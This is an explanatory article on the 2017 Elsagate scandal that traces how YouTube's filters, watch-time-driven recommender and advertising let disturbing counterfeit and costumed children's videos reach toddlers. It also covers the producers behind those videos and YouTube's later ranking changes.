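# Elsagate and algorithm-driven children's video: what the failure shows for generative AI

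## How does a video reach a child on YouTube?

In 2017, internet users gave the name Elsagate to a mass of videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids that their makers presented as suitable for young children but that contained violent, sexual, frightening or abusive material. The name combines Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, who often appeared in the videos, with "-gate", the suffix journalists attach to scandals.

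YouTube, which Google owns, lets almost anyone upload a video without having it commissioned or approved first. On a children's television channel, an editor chooses and schedules each programme. YouTube is now too large to work that way. Users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Kids content filtering explained* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, so software does most of the sorting. In 2015 the company launched YouTube Kids, a separate app that shows children a filtered subset of YouTube's videos.

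### From upload to the tablet

Suppose a studio wants three-year-olds to watch its cartoon about a pig who goes to the dentist. The studio uploads the file, writes a title, adds tags (keywords that describe the video) and picks a thumbnail, the still picture that represents the video in every list. YouTube's software uses the title and tags to help identify the video's subject. A three-year-old cannot read them and chooses almost entirely by the thumbnail. The uploader supplies all of these, so a cartoon in which the dentist tortures the pig could have the same title, tags and thumbnail.

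The studio must also declare whether it made the video for children. Every creator on YouTube has to do this, as PPC Land's *YouTube's COPPA deadline hits* (2026) explains, and YouTube's machine-learning systems may classify the video differently. The duty comes from COPPA, the American law that protects the personal data of children under 13, and YouTube introduced it in November 2019 after a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. A "Made for Kids" label switches off comments and a few other features. It records only the intended audience and doesn't mean that anyone has approved the video. Disney faced a $10 million penalty in 2025 for leaving the label off some of its videos. The complaint was that targeted advertising had reached children under 13, and it did not concern what the videos showed.

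Every upload then goes through YouTube's general automatic moderation, and a second set of automatic filters decides what enters YouTube Kids. These filters examine the thumbnail, the title and the video itself, and block the video if they find a problem in any of them, according to YouTube's April 2026 account, as summarised by PPC Land. Employees check samples of the results, and engineers use the mistakes they find to adjust the filters. Parents can also block a video from their child's profile or report it to YouTube, which removes it from the app for every family if a reviewer agrees with the report. The pig cartoon may therefore reach many children before any YouTube employee has watched it.

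YouTube's written content policies for the app are stricter than this process might suggest. They bar misleading titles and thumbnails, titles stuffed with keywords, and mash-ups of unrelated children's themes, all of which were common in Elsagate videos. But a rule against misleading thumbnails only keeps a video out if a person or a program compares the thumbnail with the whole video.

Once the cartoon is in the catalogue, it can reach a child through search. A parent or older sibling types "pig cartoon", and software returns a list. YouTube warns parents that search results in YouTube Kids have not been reviewed by humans, and lets them turn search off.

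Videos also reach children through the recommender, the software that chooses and orders the videos a viewer is offered next. In YouTube Kids, it bases recommendations on what the child has already watched and searched for, so a new profile gets no personal recommendations until it has some history. When a cartoon ends, more videos are ready, and with autoplay on, the next one starts without anyone touching the screen. A child who cannot spell can therefore keep watching new videos without typing a search. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) cites a press report that recommendations drive 70% of views on YouTube. That figure covers viewers of all ages, and the share for toddlers could be higher or lower.

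A single chosen video can also play for a long time. Woods and colleagues collected 1,032 videos that two-year-olds had recently watched. The median length was about 12 minutes, but roughly a third were compilations that combined several songs or episodes, and the longest ran for 715 minutes, or almost 12 hours.

If YouTube has admitted the studio's channel to its Partner Program, the scheme that decides which channels may earn, it can place advertisements around the cartoon, keep a share of what the advertisers pay and pass the rest to the studio. Demonetising a video or a channel stops it from earning in this way. YouTube also uses the programme's rules to discourage some kinds of video. Pal (2026) reports in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* that YouTube revised the rules in July 2026 to cut off income from low-effort "inauthentic content", but did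 not ban the use of AI.

Advertising inside YouTube Kids is more restricted. YouTube's policy team must approve each advertisement before it runs, and the app accepts none for food or drink. These limits apply only to paid advertisements. YouTube gives two examples of videos that don't count as paid advertisements: a video of trains uploaded by a toy-train company, and a user's video about making fudge that appears in a search for chocolate. The studio with the pig depends on people watching for its income, and advertisers don't pay it extra if a child becomes less afraid of the dentist.

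### YouTube Kids and the main app

YouTube Kids has three age settings: Preschool for ages 4 and under, Younger for ages 5 to 8, and Older for ages 9 to 12. It has no public comments or private messages. YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) describes the app as a "walled garden" with a curated library. In its help pages for parents, however, YouTube explains that automated systems select the videos from the wider platform, that its staff cannot review them all, and that no automated system is perfect.

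How much human checking a video has had depends on where in the YouTube Kids app a child finds it. YouTube tells parents that videos on the home screen get an extra round of human review, while an algorithm chooses what appears in search results and recommendations. The separation is incomplete, because recommended videos can also appear within the home-screen categories. YouTube's guidance is also unclear about what happens when a parent turns search off. YouTube says the child can then reach only channels that YouTube Kids has verified, but also that recommended videos, drawn from everything in the app, appear whether search is on or off. These statements are hard to reconcile, so parents can't tell from the guidance exactly what the setting does.

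A parent can avoid the problem by choosing to approve content personally. The app then shows and recommends only what that parent has picked, but the parent has to take the time to check what goes on this approved list. The setting did not exist during Elsagate in 2017, so parents using YouTube Kids relied much more heavily on the filters. YouTube added it in 2018, along with the Younger and Older settings, and added Preschool in 2019.

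The main YouTube app has a far larger catalogue than YouTube Kids, since it carries anything that YouTube's general rules allow. For children who have outgrown YouTube Kids, the company offers supervised accounts, on which a parent chooses among three levels of content. A three-year-old using a parent's tablet often has neither and watches on the parent's account. The recommender then has a single history that mixes nursery rhymes with whatever the parent watched. When Woods and colleagues collected viewing records from families, their examiners had to make sure that the parents' own videos were not included.

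### How many young children watch

Most US children aged 12 or under watch YouTube, according to their parents, and many watch it every day. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,054 US parents of children in this age group in May 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample. It found that 85% said their child watched videos on YouTube. Pew's *How parents describe their kids' tech use* breaks the answers down by age. Among parents of children under 2, 62% said their child watched YouTube, and 35% said their child watched it daily. For ages 2 to 4, the shares were 84% and 51%.

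The youngest children account for most of the recent growth. In 2020, 45% of parents with a child under 2 said the child ever watched YouTube, and in 2025, 62% said so. Daily viewing among children aged 2 to 4 rose from 38% to 51% over the same five years, while for older children it held steady.

Pew asked parents whose 2- to 4-year-old watches YouTube whether they ever watch with the child, and 93% said yes. This doesn't show how often they do, since the yes answers could include parents who watch one video a week with the child and parents who always watch. These figures also don't show which app the child uses, because the question named only "YouTube".

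Woods and colleagues asked which app children used. Their sample was 361 children, all about two years old, in one midwestern US state. Of these, 48.5% regularly watched the main YouTube, 5.5% regularly watched YouTube Kids, and 6.9% regularly watched both. Of the 220 regular viewers, 200 used the main app at least some of the time. The researchers suggest convenience as one reason, since the main app is often already on the television or phone, and report anecdotally that many of the parents had never heard of YouTube Kids.

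The sample was small and local, not nationally representative. More than half of the parents had studied beyond a four-year degree, and all the families lived within 50 miles of the university. If anything, the parents' high level of education probably makes the estimate of YouTube viewing too low, because 67% of the most educated parents had a child who watched, compared with 85% of those with a two-year degree or less. The gap between the two apps is so wide that only a very unusual sample would produce it by chance. When YouTube answers a complaint about an unsuitable video by pointing out that the video was not on YouTube Kids, it is referring to an app that most of the toddlers in this study did not use.

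In Britain, children aged 4 to 11 watched YouTube at home for an average of 6 hours 38 minutes a week in 2024, half an hour more than the year before, according to *Children and Parents* (2025) by Ofcom, the country's communications regulator. The same children spent 5 hours 7 minutes a week on everything the television broadcasters offered, including their on-demand services. These figures come from audience measurement, so they do not depend on parents' memories.

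### What the software pursues

A recommender is designed to increase a number, so the people who build it have to define a good suggestion in a form that a computer can calculate. The things that matter most are hard to calculate: a parent wants the child to enjoy something suitable and perhaps to learn from it, but nothing on the tablet measures that.

The platform instead measures engagement, meaning whatever it can record of a viewer's behaviour, such as clicks, minutes watched and likes. YouTube tells parents in its privacy notice for YouTube Kids that the app collects information about the child's use, including when the child watches a video. Watch time, the minutes a viewer spends on a video, was long a main target of YouTube's ranking.

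Even this record contains little about small children, who type few searches, write no comments and seldom press a button to rate a video. It mostly shows whether the video kept playing. A video keeps playing for a child who is delighted, but also for one who is frightened and cannot look away, or who has wandered off.

Watch time is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its owners or users want. Most proxies are useful up to a point. For example, the manager of a telephone helpline may want callers' problems solved. Solved problems are hard to count, so the manager counts calls completed per hour. That number is a fair guide to who is working well until the manager pays a bonus on it and staff learn to end difficult calls quickly. The callers ring back, and each repeat call adds to the count, so the figures improve while the service gets worse.

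AI researchers use the term objective misspecification for the general fault of giving a system a target that differs from the intended one, so that pursuing it well brings bad results. If a YouTube Kids filter meant to block frightening videos lets one through, it has failed at its task, and a better filter would help. But a recommender meant to maximise minutes watched is doing what its builders asked when it offers a frightening video because children sit through it. Making it more accurate would make the problem worse. Viewers can't tell the two cases apart, because they see a frightening video in both.

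Woods and colleagues say that a feed could favour attention-grabbing videos over educational ones if it is trained on measures such as watch time. Whether training on such measures does push poor videos at children is an empirical question.

Developers train a generative model on large collections of text, pictures, sound or video, and it then produces new material of the same kind on request. Asked for a pig in a dentist's chair, it makes a new picture or clip. A recommender, by contrast, chooses which of the videos already on the platform to offer each viewer. The makers of the 2017 videos mostly used costumes, cameras and ordinary animation software, and the recommender played a part only after they uploaded the videos. The Express Tribune's *Health experts warn YouTube AI content for babies may distort developing sense* (2025) reports that by late 2025 people were making children's clips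 with generative tools including Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's Sora. A clip made with these tools still needs a recommender or a search to reach a child.

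## What were the Elsagate videos, and who made them?

YouTube channels were pairing Elsa with Spider-Man almost three years before anyone used the word Elsagate. The oldest example in *Spider-Man and Elsa Videos / Elsagate*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopaedia Know Your Meme, is a doll scene that the channel DisneyCarToys uploaded on 30 August 2014. In it, a Spider-Man action figure watches jealously as Elsa kisses someone else. Few parents would have objected to the video, which drew more than 36 million views in three years.

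In the same year, a group of friends in Canada opened a channel called Toy Monster, which also began with toys and action figures. One of them, who gave his name only as Eric, explained what they did next in *YouTube's Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017), an article on Tubefilter, a news site for the online video industry. In the summer of 2015, the group noticed a handful of channels filming superheroes "in real life", meaning adults in costume, and decided to do the same. They launched the channel Webs and Tiaras in March 2016. From April it was among the five most-viewed channels in the world, and one of its first videos, "Spiderman & Frozen Elsa vs Joker!", had about 279 million views 14 months later.

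According to Know Your Meme, people on Reddit were asking by April 2016 what was going on with all the Elsa and Spider-Man videos. In May, Ethan and Hila Klein, who run the commentary channel h3h3Productions, speculated that bots posing as viewers were producing the view counts. In June, the Guardian wrote about Webs and Tiaras and several near-identical channels, under a headline about giant ducks and lycra.

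The first official penalty came in Vietnam. In January 2017 parents complained about a channel named Spiderman Frozen Marvel Superhero Real Life, and the broadcasting authority fined its 27-year-old owner 30 million dong, about $1,340. *Vietnam man fined for suggestive YouTube parody channel* (Tuoi Tre News, 2017) reports that the clips were labelled "kids" and that one showed Superman and Snow White naked in a bedroom. A father in Ho Chi Minh City said his kindergarten-age children had started with suitable cartoons and reached these clips through YouTube's automatic suggestions.

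English-language reporters took a darker view of the genre from February onwards. On 27 March, BBC News published *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017). Its reporters had found hundreds of videos showing familiar cartoon characters in violent or otherwise unsuitable scenes. YouTube removed several of the channels the BBC flagged.

On 23 June 2017, a Reddit user opened r/ElsaGate, a forum about the scandal. That month a moderator wrote a long post describing Elsagate as a conspiracy and predicting that every news site would soon cover it. More than 25,000 people had subscribed by December, according to Ada Derana's *Inside Elsagate* (2017), a reprint of an article from the technology site The Verge. Members collected examples that YouTube's moderation had missed, and Tubefilter's editor said that many people were getting leads from them.

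Members also came up with many unfounded theories. Some believed that the videos were a tool of mind control, or that abusers were using them to groom children. Others noticed the same colours recurring in the same order and suspected a code. A more ordinary explanation is that naming colours is a standard lesson for toddlers, and "learn colors" was a popular phrase in the titles. The moderators banned vigilantism and side theories about paedophile rings, with Pizzagate in mind. That false story of 2016, about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria, had ended with a man firing a rifle inside the restaurant.

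On 4 November 2017 The New York Times brought the story to a general readership. Earlier reports had mostly concerned the main YouTube site, but the Times described what parents had found on YouTube Kids, the filtered app. GBH's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids?* (2017) repeats one case, in which a mother found her three-year-old son watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized". Other parents had found videos of popular characters dying in a car crash or urinating on each other. Dailymotion's *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*, a repost of part of the article, quotes Malik Ducard, then YouTube's head of family and learning content, calling such videos "the extreme needle in the haystack".

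Two days later James Bridle, a writer and artist, made a much broader charge in the essay *Something Is Wrong on the Internet*. Buckingham (2018), in *The trouble with Peppa Pig*, quotes Bridle's claim that people were using YouTube to "systematically frighten, traumatize and abuse children", and notes that the essay also covered toy-unboxing channels and nursery rhymes. Within three weeks YouTube had closed the channel Toy Freaks and begun removing thousands of videos.

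By then, people had begun to confuse Elsagate with a separate problem. Reporters had found sexual comments under innocent videos of children, many of which the children had uploaded themselves, and several large advertisers froze their spending in response.

### Four kinds of video

People used the name Elsagate for four rather different kinds of video, and not everything in them was disturbing.

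The costumed videos gave the scandal its name. Tubefilter describes a typical one from the channel Webs and Tiaras, in which Spider-Man gives Elsa a pearl necklace, Catwoman tries to kill her with a poisoned gumball, and the two women fight by blowing bubbles. Nobody speaks, and royalty-free music plays throughout. Phil Ranta, an executive at Studio71, which represented the channels, thought the lack of dialogue was a large part of their success because a child in any country could follow the story.

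The Verge judged in February 2017 that many of these videos were puerile but harmless, while others contained toilet humour, violence or sexual situations. Pregnancy, injections and doctor's visits were recurring themes. In some videos Elsa gave birth, and in others Spider-Man injected her with a brightly coloured liquid.

The YouTube channel Webs and Tiaras had four billion views by February 2017, but that total is a poor measure of how much disturbing video children saw, because it includes views of content that wasn't abusive, such as a gumball fight. Tubefilter found that the channels that had turned to excrement and sexual scenes were much less popular. A few of their videos passed a million views, but most had only tens of thousands.

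Counterfeit cartoons were harder for a parent to notice. The video of a pig tortured by a dentist was real, and the journalist Laura June described it in The Outline's *YouTube has a fake Peppa Pig problem*. June's three-year-old daughter had played a video whose title was a row of hashtags, including Peppa, Pig, Dentist and Kids. *Peppa Pig* is a gentle British series for preschoolers, and in one genuine episode Peppa has her teeth cleaned. In the counterfeit, the dentist has a giant needle, the pigs are green and burglars turn up. The BBC adds that the dentist pulls out Peppa's teeth while someone cries on the soundtrack. June knew at once from the voices that something was wrong, but her daughter said she loved the video. Another channel had copied *Doc McStuffins*, a Disney series about a girl who treats her toys for made-up ailments. In the copies, the characters broke their legs and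 the bones showed.

Animators don't always intend such cartoons for children. Common Sense Media's *What's the deal with disturbing YouTube videos* (2020) places them within "YouTube Poop", a tradition of mash-ups that use familiar characters. On this view, a toddler who sees one has come across a joke meant for other people. June rejected that explanation for the videos her daughter saw, because their tags were aimed at children and they contained no joke for adults. Both explanations are probably right about some videos. The BBC found obvious parodies for adults, unauthorised copies that were otherwise harmless, and many videos that were both disturbing and close enough to the original to fool a child. Elsagate usually refers to the last group.

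Some of the videos were on very large channels. One that the BBC examined, Toys and Funny Kids Surprise Eggs, had more than five billion views and displayed a photograph of a toddler beside official-looking pictures of Peppa Pig and Thomas the Tank Engine. Its video titles included "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman".

Most of the keyword mixtures were strange rather than disturbing. A "surprise egg" video shows somebody opening chocolate eggs to reveal the toys inside. "Finger family" is a nursery song in which each finger is a member of a family. The oldest version that Bridle found for *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube* (2018) was from 2007 and had only about 200,000 views. Within a few years there were versions in many languages, with whatever cartoon characters the producer had available. Producers combined popular elements, putting superheroes into finger-family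 songs and PAW Patrol characters into eggs. A mixture became disturbing when one of its elements was disturbing, such as a violent superhero scene or a crude joke added to a nursery song.

Unlike the counterfeit cartoons, which could harm only their viewers, channels built around real children raised the worry that the child on screen might be suffering. Toy Freaks, the best known of these channels, showed a father with his two young daughters. In various videos the girls pretended to be babies, spat up food or appeared frightened or in pain. The channel had more than 8.5 million subscribers and was among the 100 most-viewed on YouTube.

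### The people behind the channels

Most producers did not answer reporters. The BBC wrote to several and got no reply. The producers that journalists or officials traced had little in common.

Eric told Tubefilter that Webs and Tiaras was a project among friends, with no larger company behind it, and that it had become their full-time work. In November 2017 the Québécois outlet Tabloïd tracked the producers to the south shore of Quebec City. They refused interviews, and one of the actors said anonymously that his contract forbade him to comment. Tabloïd also found identical videos on many channels that the same people apparently ran. The actor's contract makes the business look more organised than Eric had suggested, though a group of friends could also hire actors.

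The videos were easy to copy. Davey Orgill, who ran a family video diary with his wife, came across the format, saw the viewing figures and ordered some costumes. Three weeks later their new channel was getting 20 million views in 48 hours, and Orgill told Tubefilter that they had started making a lot of money.

At least two operations ran in Vietnam. DTiNews' *YouTubers fined for publishing inappropriate video clips* (2017) appears to cover the same fine as Tuoi Tre News, but reports that those fined were a group of 20 people aged 18 to 20. The 27-year-old may have owned the channel the younger people performed on. The authority also fined Yeah1 Network, YouTube's official partner in Vietnam, for failing to exercise editorial control.

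The other Vietnamese operation made cartoons. The New York Times linked Super Zeus TV, a channel of counterfeits, to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City. A man who worked for the site confirmed that his partners were responsible for the videos and said that a team of about 100 people was producing them. He then stopped answering. He is the only source for that figure, but the output was certainly large. The Times found similar channels with names from Greek mythology, including Super Ares TV, Super Hermes TV and Super Hera TV. Whoever ran the Super Ares account claimed that its videos served "learning and development of children". The reply to the reporter's questions, as quoted by Dailymotion, was that the character was cute, the story was funny and people should "take it easy".

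Toy Freaks was a family business started in 2012 by Greg Chism, a single father from Granite City, Illinois. After closing the channel, YouTube contacted the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, which passed the case to the Granite City police. They found no probable cause for an arrest and noted that Chism had filmed elsewhere. The case then went to the police in St. Charles, Missouri, who concluded that the videos broke no law. In December 2017 the authorities announced that Chism would not face criminal charges.

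Chism gave his account years later to the journalist Jon Ronson, for the book *The Castle* (2026). He said that several of the most criticised clips were old family videos, and that in one his younger daughter's mouth was bleeding because she had lost a milk tooth. He called some of the videos mistakes and said he regretted starting the channel. His daughters were mildly positive or ambivalent about having taken part, though they thought they probably shouldn't have done so as children.

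In China, users had copied many of the clips from YouTube to local video sites. Chinese producers also made their own, according to China News Service. Some showed children giving each other injections, and others showed adults beating children with rulers. One creator told The Beijing News that his own daughters had lined up to be spanked in his video. The authorities began a national campaign against such videos in January 2018.

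The Reddit group claimed on its rules page that most of the live-action videos came from Russia and most of the animations from India. Know Your Meme repeats this without evidence, and the producers described here worked in North America, Vietnam and China. Since nobody traced more than a small fraction of the channels, the group could still be right about the rest.

### Did software make the videos?

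After the November 2017 coverage, many people thought an algorithm had made the videos. Boing Boing's *#Elsagate* (2017) described them as "seemingly algorithmically generated" and raised the possibility, not very seriously, that a rogue AI was behind them. The A.V. Club's headline, *Take a trip to the automated hellscape of YouTube videos*, suggests much the same.

There were a huge number of these videos, with gibberish titles and the same few characters and songs in different combinations. Bridle explained why in a TED talk in April 2018. Producers earn money from views, and views depend on the software that matches similar videos, so producers fill their titles with terms from videos that are already popular. The titles make no sense, but the toddlers who watch can't read them. Someone then has to make a video that fits the title, so a person in a Spider-Man costume ends up standing in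 a garden, acting out a string of search terms. As Bridle put it, "even if you're human, you have to end up behaving like a machine".

If that is right, a video can look machine-made even though people performed all of it. Chism's story lends the argument some support, because it describes a person learning to make what YouTube's software would promote. He told Ronson that YouTube had enrolled him in an online course, given him a personal adviser, and encouraged particular titles and content to raise engagement. This is his own account, and it may be biased because YouTube shut down his channel.

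Bridle did not stick to this argument. In the same talk, Bridle said that some of the videos were "randomly assembled by software", and later that software was automatically generating children's nightmares. Bridle named no such program and admitted that it was impossible to tell who or what had made a given video. That uncertainty was reasonable at the time, but it isn't evidence that the videos were made automatically.

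Reporters' findings suggest that people made the videos. Webs and Tiaras, its Vietnamese imitators and Toy Freaks all filmed people, so only the animated videos are in doubt. The one producer of those who described the work mentioned a team of about 100. Members of the Reddit group identified the software behind some of the cartoons as CrazyTalk Animator, a commercial program for animating ready-made figures, and Boing Boing found the identification credible. Two producers who pick the same stock movement will get the same gesture, which would explain some of the eerie sameness, but a user still has to choose the figure and the movement. No generative model in 2017 could produce a watchable cartoon several minutes long.

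Real automation is most plausible for the simplest videos. A finger-family song has a fixed tune and a fixed number of fingers, so a short program could swap in new characters and export a new version each time. Some producers may well have done this. But none of the reporters who traced a channel found a program making videos unattended, and there is no estimate of how many videos were made that way.

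Skeptics suspected that bots were inflating Webs and Tiaras' views, because the channel had switched off the like and dislike buttons on many videos and the comments were mostly gibberish. The producers replied that the gibberish came from small children hitting the keyboard, and that most of their views came from YouTube's suggested videos, since toddlers watch the same things over and over. Eric denied ever using bots and argued that YouTube would have noticed if the team had broken its rules, which is a poor argument given how much else YouTube had failed to notice. Toddlers did not write all the comments, either. The Awl, an online magazine, found that similar channels had posted hundreds of positive comments under such videos, apparently to attract clicks. Still, nobody has produced evidence that bots inflated the views, and small children rewatching videos would be enough to explain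 the high numbers.

The clearest automation was in YouTube's software, which filtered uploaded videos, recommended them and placed advertisements on them. People did most of the acting, animating and titling, with that software in mind. The main difference in recent AI-made children's videos is that a program can also produce the pictures, voices and script.

### The finds of 2021 and 2022

YouTube removed much of the older material at the end of 2017, but reporters kept finding similar videos. In March 2021 Wired found dozens of grotesque animated videos aimed at fans of the video games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*. They appeared on YouTube's topic and hashtag pages, which Wired thought the company was hardly moderating. One livestream's thumbnail showed inflated breasts holding up a brick of excrement in the style of *Minecraft*.

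Wired said this was not "a direct Elsagate repeat". The videos were not on YouTube Kids, and much of the shocking content was in the thumbnail rather than the video. A parent who glances at the screen therefore has a better chance of noticing it than with the false Peppa Pig, where an innocent picture led to a frightening cartoon.

A more worrying Newsweek report in April 2022 described cartoons that put characters from *Five Nights at Freddy's* and *Poppy Playtime*, two horror games popular with children, in stories that included murder, school shootings, date-rape drugs and the physical abuse of children. The frightening content was in the videos as well as the thumbnails, and YouTube had not age-restricted any of the videos Newsweek found.

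These characters come from games meant to scare the player, so the cartoons did not betray a preschooler's trust the way a tortured Peppa Pig does. They probably also drew a somewhat older audience. YouTube answered that it had not found the content in YouTube Kids, the app it recommends for children under 13. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, thought this answer was inadequate because children could still reach the videos on the main app.

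## How did ranking and advertising reward these videos?

The producers depended on YouTube's recommender to show families their superhero skits and counterfeit cartoons, because most families did not search for them. Google engineers described the recommender publicly in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). It used two neural networks, programs that learn to make predictions from past examples. The first picked candidate videos from the whole catalogue, and the second ranked them.

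### Picking a few hundred candidates

Scoring every video on YouTube each time someone opens a page would take far too long, so the first network cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates. It predicts what a viewer will watch next from coarse facts such as their watch and search history. In training, a video that a viewer finished counts as a success. If a toddler has watched ten Spider-Man skits on the family tablet, the candidates will largely be videos that similar households went on to watch.

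YouTube later ran several selection programs side by side. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) mentions one that matches the topic of the current video and another that finds videos people often watch with it. A video that none of these programs picks never reaches the ranking stage, so a new, unknown channel gains a lot from resembling something popular.

### Ranking by expected watch time

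The second network scores only a few hundred videos, so it can use much more detail about each one. Producers knew its target by early 2017. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quoted the engineers' statement that the final objective was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression occurs each time YouTube shows a viewer a video's thumbnail and title. The score therefore estimates how many minutes, on average, a particular person will watch after seeing a particular thumbnail. Most impressions lead to no viewing because the viewer doesn't click.

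The engineers estimated this number with weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression predicts yes-or-no events, such as clicks. For each impression, the network computes a number z from data about the viewer and the video, and converts it into the probability of a click, q = 1/(1 + e^−z). The odds of a click, q/(1 − q), equal e^z. If YouTube shows a video N times and viewers click on it k times, the best-fitting odds are k/(N − k), the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks.

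In the weighted version, an impression without a click still counts once, but a click counts as many times as the minutes that the viewer then watched. A ten-minute view has ten times the weight of a one-minute view. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) works through the effect on the odds. If the k views lasted T₁, T₂, … T_k minutes, then

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

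Dividing the top and the bottom by N gives

odds = E(T) / (1 − p)

where E(T) is the average number of minutes per impression, counting zero for everyone who didn't click, and p = k/N is the click-through rate. Since 1/(1 − p) = 1 + p + p² + …, the odds are very close to E(T) when p is small. The 2022 paper puts YouTube's click-through rate at around 0.01, which would make the odds about 1% too high. So although the network has the form of a click predictor, its odds are an estimate of minutes watched. To rank the candidates, the software only has to compute e^z for each and sort them.

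The deep network predicted watch time better than the older statistical models, according to *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a blog summary of the paper of the same title.

### Two cartoons about a dentist

As an example with invented figures, suppose YouTube shows two Peppa Pig cartoons to similar families, 1,000 times each. One is the real episode in which Peppa has her teeth cleaned. The other is a counterfeit with a giant needle and a more striking thumbnail.

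| | Genuine episode | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 40 | 90 |
| Average minutes per click | 8 | 5 |
| Total minutes | 320 | 450 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Odds | 320/960 = 0.33 | 450/910 = 0.49 |

The counterfeit ranks higher, even though the children who click on it watch less of it. For the genuine episode to rank as high, each viewer would have to watch almost 12 minutes of it. The approximation slightly favours the counterfeit, because it overstates minutes per impression by about 10% for the counterfeit and 4% for the genuine episode.

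The calculation doesn't depend on what happens in the dentist's chair. If the two cartoons swapped numbers, they would swap places in the ranking. The real network uses facts about a video's content, but only to predict clicks and minutes watched.

YouTube judged content separately from the ranking score. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube wrote that since 2011 it had used classifiers, programs that sort videos into categories, to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations. In 2016 it started to exclude videos that were likely to show minors in risky situations. But a counterfeit that the classifiers missed competed with the genuine episode on watch time alone.

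### From clicks to minutes to satisfaction

When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everybody much the same list. Clicks later became an important signal. By 2011 the company had noticed that a click did not mean the viewer had found what they wanted. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The fan keeps clicking, and the recommender counts each click as a success even when the video is not what the fan wanted.

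YouTube therefore changed its Suggested Videos in March 2012 to favour watch time, and did the same for search that October. It summed up the results of the search experiment as "less clicking, more watching". YouTube later said that views fell by 20% as soon as it added watch time to the recommendations. It accepted the loss.

YouTube also had a commercial motive for focusing on watch time. In September 2012, it told creators that the focus "opens up more revenue opportunities for you" (YouTube, 2012). *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its explanation to creators, compared the four billion hours that people watched on the site each month with the several hours of television that an average household watched each day, and concluded that YouTube had a lot of growing to do. Four billion hours a month is about 130 million a day. A few years later, a source told Business Insider, for *The 'terrifying'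 moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, that daily viewing had passed 500 million hours.

Watch time was a better target than clicks. In the dentist example, the counterfeit beats the genuine episode by 90 to 40 on clicks, but only by 450 to 320 on minutes. A misleading thumbnail helped a video much less once viewers who left early added little to its ranking. But the change didn't hurt a fake Peppa Pig video that a three-year-old watched to the end.

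The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube had rebuilt its business around watch time and used metrics of this kind as goals for most business and technical decisions, including how it paid its staff.

YouTube later added measures of satisfaction. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people respond, so YouTube trained a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have replied. YouTube's account doesn't include the year the surveys began to affect ranking. In April 2019, the company was still working out how a new measure called "quality watch time" should operate, according to the Los Angeles Times.

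Zhao and colleagues published the fullest description of the new approach later that year. Their network makes separate predictions about engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, star ratings and dismissals (when a viewer asks YouTube to remove a recommendation). The system multiplies these predictions together, using weights that the engineers tuned by hand.

These weights can determine which video ranks higher. Suppose viewers give the genuine dentist episode 4.5 stars and the counterfeit 2.5. If the score is minutes per impression multiplied by stars, the genuine episode scores 1.44 and the counterfeit 1.13. If the score uses the square root of the stars, which halves their weight, the counterfeit ranks higher, with 0.71 to the genuine episode's 0.68. YouTube has never published the weights it used.

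In live tests on YouTube, Zhao and colleagues' best network increased the time people spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and their survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a simpler design. Satisfaction could therefore rise without reducing viewing time. But the experiment compared network designs, so it doesn't show how much the satisfaction measures improved the recommendations.

The surveys probably don't help much with toddlers. A three-year-old can't answer one, so any rating predicted for the family tablet is presumably based on answers from people old enough to read the question.

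### What YouTube has disclosed since

YouTube's engineers have continued to publish, and watch time appears in most of what they describe. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, presented the formula that YouTube was then using to order videos on its watch page, home page and Shorts, its feed of brief vertical videos. They picture a viewer going down a list who, at each video, clicks, leaves the page or moves on to the next. The system ranks each video by

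[P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

where lift is the extra reward that YouTube expects, now and later, if the viewer clicks on the video instead of leaving. The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches".

The lift term matters because a person who leaves one page may come back through another. When the engineers set the value of leaving to zero, the company's main measure improved by 0.2% on the watch page but worsened by 0.46% across the platform. In 2016 the published target was the number of minutes a viewer was expected to watch after one impression. By 2024 the system was also designed to predict the value of the viewer's later visits.

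Candidate selection has changed more. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to recommend videos. Each video gets a short code based on its content, and the model writes out the codes of videos the viewer is likely to want next. It learns from the videos people clicked on, and a "handcrafted reward" determines which clicks count most. The viewing histories it reads include how long the person watched each video and what share they finished.

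In *Tokens are All You Need*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used similar codes in ranking. Videos with similar content share the first parts of their codes, so the software can predict how viewers will respond to a new upload from how they responded to videos like it. Replacing individual video identities with these codes on the home page raised the click-through rate of videos less than a week old by about 1%. YouTube's engineers wanted to help new videos find an audience, but this might also help a new copy of a popular cartoon. The engineers judged their live experiments by "Online Satisfied Engagement", a proprietary measure that combines long watch time with positive actions such as likes and saves.

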